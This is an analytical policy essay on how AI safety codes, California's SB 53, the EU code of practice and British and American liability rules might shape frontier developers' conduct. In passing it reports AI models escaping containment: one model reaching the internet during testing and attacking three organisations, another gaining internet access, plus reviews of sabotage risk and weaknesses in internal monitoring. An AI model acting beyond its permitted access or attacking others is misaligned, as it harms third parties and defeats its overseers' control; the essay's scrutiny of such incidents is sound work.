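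There is a reasonable case for two documents. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as partly a way to advance the science of managing severe risks, and a company may experiment less if a failed experiment could lead to a fine. But the detailed commitments remain voluntary and the enforceable ones leave the company more discretion, which confirms the worry that SB 53 encourages companies to promise less by penalising them for breaking promises.

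OpenAI's framework also shows how a developer treats outside standards when the law requires it only to describe its approach to them. OpenAI writes that its approach to frontier risk is "informed by" several standards and laws, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and NIST's risk management framework. A reader cannot tell which of their recommendations OpenAI adopted, which it rejected or why.

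OpenAI is more definite about information security. It says that its programme is "aligned with" four named ISO standards, and that outside auditors test whether its security controls worked over a period of time. Business customers have demanded such evidence from software suppliers for years, and an industry of auditors provides it. Customers probably also had more influence than legislators on Anthropic's decision to seek certification under ISO 42001, which it obtained in January 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect.

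A duty to consider a safety code would probably produce many statements that a decision was "informed by" the code. The developer in the running example could truthfully say this about its decision to skip an outside test for biological weapons risk.

### Disputes over whether companies kept their own rules

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model that it classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. But OpenAI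 also says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

The same month, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

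The xAI case predates SB 53 and is easier to judge because the company had set a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI wrote that it would not deploy a model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

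No court or regulator has ruled on any of these cases. In all three, the company defended itself by interpreting its own rule narrowly. It lost nothing by doing so, and the release stood. A duty to consider would make such arguments unnecessary, because a company could admit departing from the code and still comply with the law.

### Who signed the EU code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, note that Meta must still comply with the Act itself.

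The companies that signed have not consistently outscored the one that refused.

| Company | White House commitments, score to end of 2024 | EU code | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Signed | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Signed | C+ | C |
| Google | 76.7% | Signed | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | Refused | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Did not take part | Signed safety chapter only | D | F |
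| Mistral | Did not take part | Signed | F | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking after refusing to sign the code, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh after signing the safety chapter. Mistral finished last, but this does not prove a breach, because the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Still, signing the code is, on its own, weak evidence of how a company will perform.

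### What signatories changed

Most of the measures in the code were already common among leading developers. Similarly, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, American states had passed bills that mirrored industry practice but not more demanding ones. A company that complies with such a law may have changed nothing, so the best places to look for an effect are the few points where a code went beyond what its signatories were already doing.

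One such point is harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The EU code requires signatories to manage this risk, but SB 53 does not. According to METR, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's document for the EU and California covers exactly the code's four categories of risk, including manipulation, an addition that is hard to explain without the code.

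But OpenAI added little more than a heading. It calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and says it estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories. It also argues, perhaps correctly, that monitoring how people use a released model will often work better against manipulation than testing the model beforehand. Still, the code led OpenAI to address manipulation publicly and explain its approach, which is roughly what defenders of a duty to consider hope for. Google DeepMind also added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published the code.

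OpenAI's framework also follows the code on record-keeping, which could matter more. The company says it records two things the code calls for, namely why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. A regulator could compare such a record with what happened later, but could do very little with the one-line note in the running example.

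The code recommends giving outside testers at least twenty business days, and when it came out some were getting much less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside group had to test new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. There appears to be no public comparison of how many days outside evaluators have had since the code took effect, so nobody outside the companies and the Commission can tell whether signatories have changed how much time they give them.

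### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, it would put specified safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026 the company released a third version without the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's staff gave two reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not sensibly bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

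His argument is serious, because a rule that punishes honest measurement can make measurement worse. The usual remedy is to have someone else do the measuring, and Anthropic partly did this. Its new policy introduced regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed part of the first one. METR also reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. So Anthropic gave up the commitment most likely to stop it, but let outsiders see more of its work.

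Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused the industry of moving the goalposts. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said AI companies were "planning to release" new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it bound only Anthropic.

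SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from abandoning its pledge. When the company published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensured that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months later, the company openly abandoned the pledge, which was in its voluntary policy, not in the framework it had written for the law.

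OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause, and some now make their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Meanwhile, the same companies were publishing longer frameworks to meet legal deadlines. The Future of Life Institute found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who could stop a release. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group.

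Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge is also a reason to doubt that a duty to consider safety codes would have preserved it. A company that fears falling behind needs to know that its rivals will pause too. If developers only have to consider a recommendation to pause, each knows that the others may carry on.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

There was another incident like the Hugging Face hack in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its own model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU code a year earlier, and both had frameworks under SB 53. OpenAI's framework applied mainly to released models, and covered models used internally only "in some cases".

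OpenAI then changed its practice, which meant substantial interruptions to its training. It announced a two-week pause of some training in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

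OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. For the developer in the running example, someone would have to argue in writing that the model was safe without an outside test. But OpenAI's own reviewers decide whether the argument is good enough.

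The incidents are the best explanation for the pauses. No code called for OpenAI to stop training for eleven days. The September pause followed directly from an incident, and the new controls address how the models got out.

Fear of enforcement may have contributed to the September pause, because by then the EU could enforce its rules and Bonta was investigating the company. No public evidence shows whether the motive was this fear, alarm at what OpenAI's models had done, or both.

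The EU code may have influenced the form of the response more than the decision to respond. Safety cases resemble the written justification of acceptable risk that the code already required, and OpenAI had promised such justifications in May. The code may therefore have provided a ready-made procedure once the company had a strong reason to use one. A duty to consider a code could be useful in the same way. It would not have prevented the accident, but people who already know what the code recommends can act faster afterward.

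These pauses are the clearest case of a frontier developer giving up valuable time for safety. They count against the view that competition makes such sacrifices impossible. But OpenAI paused after a public failure, and safety codes are meant to make companies act before one happens.

### The Commission's questions

The European Commission has taken the first steps towards testing whether the code's signatories met their obligations. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor their models' use. It sent them after deciding that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

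The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers were already disputing the point in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

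Whatever their outcome, the requests show what a regulator's powers add to a code, because the AI Office could ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more documents than they had chosen to disclose. Under a duty only to consider the code, with no enforcer, the companies alone would have decided what to disclose.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest voluntary text dates from 4 December 2026. In September, King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could support a common set of principles. Confidential talks followed, with help from a British charity, and the result appears in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories of the ten principles.

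The signatories agree that AI should serve people and the environment, that its benefits should be shared fairly, and that humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

It is too early for any record of compliance, and there may never be a clear one. After scoring the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues advised governments to make such promises precise, aim them at particular kinds of company and let the public verify them. A promise of twenty days of outside testing before every major release would be much easier to check than a promise to share benefits fairly, because companies and critics can disagree indefinitely about what is fair.

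The principles could still help people inside the companies. An employee who objects to handing an important decision to a model can now cite the employer's public promise. This benefit is modest, and a duty to consider a more detailed safety code would increase it.

### What the record can show about a duty to consider

These companies chose which codes to sign rather than being assigned to them at random, and those already closest to meeting a code had the least reason to refuse it. Most of them also faced several codes and laws at once, so a change in a company's safety practices in 2026 could be a response to California's rules, the EU's rules, a customer or an accident.

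Comparing 2023 with 2026 directly is misleading because commercial pressure rose over the same period. Safety pledges became weaker as codes multiplied, but they might have weakened further without the codes. Companies that published better frameworks may have done so because their models had become more dangerous and their customers more nervous, rather than because of the codes.

SB 53 and the EU scheme both require developers to do more than consider safety codes. If they have so far produced mainly new documents, a weaker duty would probably not achieve more. But SB 53's penalties seem to have made companies cautious about what they promise, so a developer that could not be fined for departing from a code might describe its departures more frankly. However, the British boards that had to comply with their code or explain why they hadn't also faced no fines for departing from it, and most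 of their explanations were poor.

The comparison between OpenAI's two frameworks is more informative than any of the overall scores, because the same company wrote both and both were in use at the same time. It suggests that a code can lead a developer to consider a neglected risk, but it does not show that OpenAI made its models less manipulative.

Developers could fairly easily provide better evidence by publishing how many days outside evaluators had with each new model. Researchers could then compare releases before and after the Commission's powers began in August 2026. Meta, which rejected the code, would be a useful but imperfect comparison because it is still subject to the Act.

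## Making a safety code count as evidence in court

A developer that considers a safety code and lawfully rejects its recommendations can still lose in court over that choice. This can happen if the developer also owes another duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care, and a court uses the code to judge whether the developer met that duty. British courts have used the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, in this way since the 1930s.

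British statutes give different codes different amounts of evidential weight. The table lists four rules, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the court does with the code | Statute | Codes covered |
|---|---|---|
| It may treat a departure as tending to prove or disprove liability | Road Traffic Act 1988, section 38 | The Highway Code |
| It must take relevant provisions into account | Data Protection Act 2018, section 127; Online Safety Act 2023, section 50 | The Information Commissioner's codes; Ofcom's codes |
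| It must treat a company that followed the code as having met the duty | Online Safety Act 2023, section 49 | Ofcom's codes |
| It must treat a departure as proof of the breach, unless the defendant complied in another way | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, section 17 | Approved codes on workplace safety |

None of these rules makes it unlawful merely to depart from a code.

### Drivers and the Highway Code

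Under section 38, a driver does not commit an offence just by ignoring advice in the Highway Code. But in any civil or criminal case, either side may rely on the driver's failure to follow it as tending to prove or disprove any liability.

The Court of Appeal case *Lac & Ors v Clayton* (2009) is an example. On a wet night in 2003, Minh Lac lost control of his car on a flyover in east London where diesel had spilled. He moved the car to the side of the road and got out with his two passengers to look at the damage. A minute or two later another driver, Clayton, skidded into the parked car, killing one passenger and injuring the other two men. Clayton admitted causing the crash but argued that the three men were partly to blame, because the Highway Code advises people to move to a safe place after an accident.

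Clayton lost. Lady Justice Smith accepted that the Code was relevant even where its words did not strictly apply, and that courts could adapt its advice with common sense. But she said the Code "did not impose any higher or different standard" from ordinary care. She thought there probably was a safer place further down the slope, but the men had not been negligent, because they were shaken and no spot was obviously safe. In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), which concerned a pedestrian hit by a car at night, the same court had held that a breach of the Code creates no presumption of negligence.

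Obeying the Code does not protect a road user from a lawsuit either, because, as Bikelawyer's *Personal injuries Motorcycle accidents* (2024) explains, someone who obeyed it can still have been negligent.

If a safety code had this status, victims of a biological attack could cite its recommendation on outside testing against a developer that skipped the test. The developer could answer that its own biologists had tested the model thoroughly, and the court would weigh both points. A developer that had planned its release for months could not expect the same sympathy as Lac and his passengers, who had only a minute or two to think just after a frightening accident.

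### Codes that courts must take into account

Section 127 of the Data Protection Act requires a court to take account of any provision in the Information Commissioner's codes that was in force at the relevant time and bears on a question in the case. The Commissioner must do the same when enforcing the law. Section 50 of the Online Safety Act contains much the same rule for Ofcom's codes.

In effect, these statutes place a duty to consider on the judge instead of the company. At trial, this may add little to the Highway Code rule, since whichever side a code favours will cite it anyway, but it gives the losing side a ground of appeal if the judge ignored the code. The duty suits judges better because they publish reasons and answer to appeal courts, as American judges do when they depart from sentencing guidelines. Neither section appears to have decided the outcome of a reported case.

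The Commissioner is preparing a code on AI and automated decision-making, under regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects this code to carry the same weight as the Children's Code but not to take effect until 2027 (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). It will cover both developing and using AI, and the Commissioner has made the development of foundation models (also called general-purpose models) a priority for scrutiny. Fines for breaking the underlying data protection law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

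But the code will concern personal data. It could help decide a case against a developer that trained a model on medical records without a lawful basis, but not a case against one that skipped a test for biological weapons risk.

### When following the code is enough

Ofcom's codes recommend measures for meeting the Online Safety Act's duties. Under section 49, a platform that takes the recommended measures counts as having met the duty they relate to. Compliance then depends only on whether the platform did what the code describes, which is much easier to judge than whether it did enough. No court appears to have decided a case on this section either.

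If a similar rule applied to AI, a developer that commissioned the outside test would have met its duty on that point even if the testers missed the danger. A developer that skipped the test would not have this protection, but a court would not presume that it had broken the law.

This gives a cautious company a strong reason to follow the code and no legal reason to go beyond it. The Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, has objected that a platform can follow Ofcom's codes without addressing a risk it knows about. A court applying the Highway Code rule could still find such a company at fault.

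### When departing from the code proves the breach

Section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* starts gently. A failure to observe an approved code "shall not of itself render him liable to any civil or criminal proceedings". In a prosecution, though, the code can do much of the prosecutor's work:

1. The prosecutor identifies a legal requirement for which there was an approved code at the time.
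2. The prosecutor proves that the defendant departed from a relevant provision of that code.
3. The court then treats the breach as proved on that point, unless the defendant satisfies it that it met the requirement in another way.

This reverses the burden of proof, but it is still weaker than a duty to comply with the code. The Health and Safety Executive's guide *Public documents* explains that where regulations make a document's standards mandatory, non-compliance is itself a breach. An employer that departs from an approved code can still win by proving that its own method met the law.

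No reported case appears to have depended on section 17, perhaps because prosecutors seldom need it. Under the Act's general duties, they only have to prove a risk of injury, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*. The employer must then show that it did what was reasonably practicable. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this burden was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers choose to run a regulated business and know best what precautions they took. Both reasons would also apply to frontier developers.

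Under such a rule, the developer in the running example would have to prove that its own testing met the legal standard. It could not defend itself by saying that the outside test would have delayed the release. If it had kept no record of its own tests, it would probably lose, whereas under the Highway Code rule missing evidence would hurt the victims, who have to prove their case. Section 17 therefore gives companies a reason to keep good records without ordering them to.

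Section 17 resembles the EU's AI Act in this respect, since both turn on whether the company's alternative was adequate.

### The argument over the cyber security code

In 2026 MPs debating the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill argued about how much weight a code should have. The bill would update the security duties of essential services and extend them to data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT. It does not regulate frontier models as such, but a government amendment of 19 October would help ministers understand how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

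Clause 36 lets the Secretary of State issue a code of practice on meeting the security duties. Clause 37 requires consultation and gives either House of Parliament 40 days to reject a draft. Clause 38 sets out the code's legal effect, and clause 39 covers its withdrawal.

A committee of MPs debated these clauses on 10 February, and TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 36* (2026) has the transcript. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the code as formal guidance that would not be binding. Courts and regulators would have to consider it as evidence when they assessed compliance, which puts it in the same category as the data protection codes. Narayan said organisations that took a different approach "may need to explain why their approach still meets the required standards". That sounds a little like section 17, but he said nothing to suggest that the burden of proof would shift.

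Ben Spencer, who spoke for the Conservative opposition, replied that the code was "binding in all but name" because courts could admit it as evidence. He asked for time for companies to prepare. His colleague Alison Griffiths wanted an assurance that codes would not "quietly harden into rigid compliance rules". Narayan promised to review the codes and to consult businesses on any changes.

Spencer's phrase overstates the legal effect. Clayton could cite the Highway Code against Lac but still lost. The phrase may be accurate about how companies will behave, though, because a company with few lawyers will often find it cheaper to follow a code than to defend an alternative to its regulator. People who want a safety code to change what developers do would welcome that pressure if the code is good.

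Spencer, a former psychiatrist, then raised the Mental Health Act code and the rule from *Munjaz* that hospitals may depart from the code only for cogent reasons. He asked whether clause 38 would override that case law. Narayan agreed to write to the committee.

That question appears to have no published answer. Narayan sent a letter on 19 February, but the passages that Spencer read out in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) concern national security directions and the government's own cyber security. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) lists another letter, dated 14 July, about the food sector, connected devices and the bill's protections.

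The cogent reasons test would probably not apply to private companies. Courts developed it in judicial review of a public hospital, and the judges in *Brown* took into account whether Parliament had specified the consequences of ignoring a code, as clause 38 does. A company would have to show that its security was good enough, but not that it had a convincing reason for choosing a different method. But a regulator is a public body, so it might well have to give cogent reasons if it disregarded the code when assessing a company.

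The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will take up the Commons' changes on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Lords committee thinks the bill does not introduce the security standards Britain needs.

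### Industry custom in American negligence law

American courts give weight to codes mostly without a statute requiring them to. In a negligence case, an industry's standards and customs are evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, but whether a company followed them does not settle whether it was negligent.

The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led a prudent captain to take shelter. Although only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible. He wrote that a whole industry could be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal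 disregard will not excuse their omission".

A developer therefore could not escape liability merely by showing that its rivals also skipped outside tests. But the owners' failure was easy to criticise, because a radio was cheap and its value at sea was obvious. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. An outside test can delay a valuable release, and nobody knows in advance whether it will find anything, so victims would need expert evidence that the test was worth its cost.

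Courts also look at written standards. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college footballer lost part of his broken leg after a hospital put it in a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider state regulations, a private accreditation body's standards and the hospital's own bylaws. These helped the jury decide what care the hospital owed, but did not settle the question. A jury could use a voluntary safety code in the same way as the accreditation standards.

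### A company's own promises

Frontier developers have written detailed safety frameworks, and a victim's lawyer would want to show a jury any promise in them that the developer broke. Courts usually admit such documents but are wary of treating them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle relied on the store's manual for employees. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions allowed jurors to measure reasonable care by Wal-Mart's own rules. The court did not want to discourage companies from setting themselves a higher standard than the law requires. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's highest court had gone further and excluded a streetcar company's rules for its staff.

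If the developer promised in its framework to get an outside test before every major release, it could argue that it had promised more than reasonable care requires. That argument would be weaker if an official code recommended the same test, because the promise would match what outside experts thought sensible. A code can therefore make a developer's commitments more useful as evidence, even if the developer has no legal duty to follow the code.

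Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" in American negligence law. Their main example is NIST guidance from 2024, which suggests that developers "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many developers had no such public plan, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies already appear to be breaching a duty of care.

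A company that has publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and promised to follow a standard does give a plaintiff useful evidence. But the conclusion is too strong. NIST tells companies to apply its framework as best suits their needs, so a court could find that a company acted reasonably without adopting every suggestion. The lack of a plan would also matter only if having one would have prevented the plaintiff's injury. And the gap has narrowed, since most of the frameworks METR later compared give conditions for halting development.

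A developer that had a duty to consider a safety code could hardly claim that it had never heard of the dangers it describes. This would often make little difference to whether the developer was liable, because negligence depends mostly on what a reasonable company would have known. It could matter more to punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, and a note showing that an executive read a warning about biological weapons and rejected the test to save time would help to prove it.

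### Outdated codes and weak codes

A code may be obsolete by the time a court uses it. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*, Ben Lyons, a witness on the cyber bill, says that AI "is significantly changing cyber-security". Narayan argued that ministers could update the code as threats changed, but each revision would need consultation and up to 40 days before Parliament. The Information Commissioner's AI code will arrive at least seven months after the regulations that required it.

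The harm from an outdated code depends on which rule applies. Under the Highway Code rule, an expert can testify that a recommendation no longer makes sense, and the court can ignore it. Under section 17, a developer that has moved to a better method must prove that the method meets the law, which costs money but is possible if the method is better. Under section 49, by contrast, a company can follow an old recommendation that it knows is inadequate and still count as having complied until the regulator changes the code. For technology that changes quickly, letting a court consider a code is safer than making the code conclusive in the company's favour.

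Industry may also write weak codes, or lobby public bodies into writing them. Companies know what is at stake, and the technology trade association techUK wrote in a briefing on the cyber bill that details left to secondary legislation and guidance "will ultimately determine" how proportionate and effective the law is. Clause 37 offers limited protection, because either House can reject a weak code but cannot strengthen it.

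A weak code can still do damage, even though *The T.J. Hooper*, the usual reply to this worry, allows a court to demand more than the industry does. If the official code did not mention outside testing, a developer could tell a jury that the government's own experts had not thought it necessary. Edelman's research on employment law also suggests that judges may come to accept a common procedure as adequate without asking whether it works. Judges are less likely to do this if the code states what each measure should achieve, because a plaintiff can then show that the measure fell short.

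### Whether written reasons discourage candour

A company that writes down why it rejected a recommendation may create evidence that can be used against it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld a verdict for a teenager who was severely burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire. Jurors had heard that Ford's crash tests exposed the weakness of the fuel tank and that managers knew of cheap fixes. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

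The economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to this kind of record in a study published in 2000. He gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service hypothetical cases about car safety. They tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Mock jurors do not hear weeks of evidence or deliberate as real ones do, but the result gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against candid notes like the one in the running example, which weighs safety against a launch date.

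American courts offer little protection for such notes. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to let the company withhold them. It reasoned that companies have enough reasons to hold safety reviews even without confidentiality, including the wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits. The federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, but that rule does not cover reasons a developer wrote down before a release.

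Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite, that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear power by Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and found that good records of how a company governs its risks can significantly reduce its legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. This is mainly evidence of what professionals expect, and it comes from an industry whose regulators already demand extensive records. The finding may also apply mostly to companies whose records show they were careful.

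After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, according to a 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. It also concerned disclosures to patients after an error, when a quick apology and payment can prevent a lawsuit, whereas a developer's note about a skipped test offers victims neither an apology nor payment.

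The worry about candour is therefore well founded for companies that can choose what they write down. If a statute requires reasons, leaving them out is a breach and looks suspicious in court. The remaining danger is a bland statement drafted by lawyers, like many of the explanations British companies give for departing from the corporate governance code. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by requiring facts as well as reasons, because it is harder to be vague about how many days a test lasted than about motives.

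Lawmakers could also keep some records out of civil trials. American law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, though they can use much of the underlying factual evidence. A similar rule could let a developer explain its decision frankly to a regulator. Victims could not use the most revealing account of that decision as evidence, so lawmakers would need to be confident that the regulator would read it and act.

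### No evidence without a case

Evidence rules matter only if there is a duty to enforce and someone brings a case. The Highway Code influences so many claims because drivers already owe other road users a duty of care, accidents are common and insurers know how courts treat the Code. Most claims settle, so the Code affects many more settlements than judgments. A safety code for frontier AI would have no comparable stream of cases to influence. Courts have also barely begun to decide when a developer owes a duty of care to people harmed by a third party using its model.

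For the most serious risks, a negligence case also comes too late. Kierans and colleagues accept that negligence law acts after the event and cannot prevent every harm, so they want regulation as well. The prospect of a lawsuit may still affect a release if the company's lawyers or insurers take it seriously. But a developer that thinks an attack is unlikely, or that nobody could trace one to its model, has little reason to give up an early launch.

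Lawmakers can meet much of this objection by attaching the code to a duty to limit risk instead of a duty not to cause injury. British prosecutors can use the 1974 Act before anyone is hurt, because exposing people to a risk can itself be an offence. The cyber bill would also let regulators use the code to assess a company's security before an attack succeeds. If developers had a duty to keep the risk of biological misuse acceptably low, a regulator could cite the skipped test as soon as it learned of the release. The developer would then have to defend its own testing while it could still withdraw the model, at least if it had kept the model on its own servers.

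## Tying a safety code to liability, immunity and fines

A developer deciding whether to commission an outside test will compare what the test costs with what skipping it might cost. Lawmakers can change that comparison by making it more expensive to depart from a safety code, through damages or fines, or by rewarding companies that follow it, usually with a safe harbour. A duty merely to consider the code does not penalise companies for departing from it or reward them for following it.

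### When an outside test pays for itself

A company that cares only about money will adopt a safeguard if

**c < L(p₀q₀ − p₁q₁) + fines avoided**

The cost of the safeguard is c, the loss if something goes wrong is L, the chance of that happening is p, and the chance that the company then has to pay for it is q. A 0 means without the safeguard and a 1 means with it. Multiplying L, p and q gives the damages the company should expect to pay on average.

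Suppose the outside test for biological risks costs the developer £9m in fees, staff time and delay, and an attack using the model would cause £2bn of damage. The chance of an attack is 1% without the test and 0.4% with it, because the testers may find a weakness that the developer can fix. If an attack happens despite the test, the developer has a 5% chance of having to pay. These probabilities are invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real ones with confidence. They are useful for comparing legal rules, but not for predicting what any company will do.

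With the test, the developer's expected damages are £2bn × 0.4% × 5%, or £0.4m. Without it, they depend on how easily victims could win in court.

| Legal rule | Chance of paying if it skipped the test (q₀) | Expected damages without the test | Saving from the test | Worth £9m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare duty to consider | 10% | £2m | £1.6m | No |
| Code counts as evidence | 40% | £8m | £7.6m | No |
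| Reversed burden of proof | 80% | £16m | £15.6m | Yes |

The test prevents £12m of expected loss, so it is worth its cost to society under all three rules. Under the first two, the developer still skips it because victims would bear most of the loss. The developer commissions the test only if its chance of having to pay is above 47%.

The reversed burden has the opposite fault, because a developer that saves £15.6m by following the code would buy a safeguard that cost £14m and prevented the same £12m of loss. Of that saving, £9.6m comes from making an attack less likely. The other £6m comes from making the developer much less likely to pay for an attack that happens anyway, which only moves the loss from the company to the victims. With these numbers, the incentive becomes too strong once the chance of having to pay passes 62%. A developer might then pay for elaborate tests mainly to impress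 a jury, or hold back a model whose benefits outweigh its risks.

The result also depends on how likely managers think an attack is. If they think it is half as likely, both with and without the test, the saving under a reversed burden falls to £7.8m and they skip the test. The formula also leaves out reputation and conscience, which may lead some developers to test even when it costs more than it saves.

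The table assumes no fines. Under a bare duty to consider, even a large fine would not change the table, because the developer avoids the fine by considering the code, whether or not it then commissions the test.

### Safe harbours already in force

Full immunity for companies that follow a code reduces q₁ to zero, which in the example removes the remaining £0.4m of expected damages. Under a bare duty to consider, the test then saves the company £2m instead of £1.6m, still far less than the test costs. A company that expects to escape liability even without the test has little reason to pay for it just to guarantee immunity.

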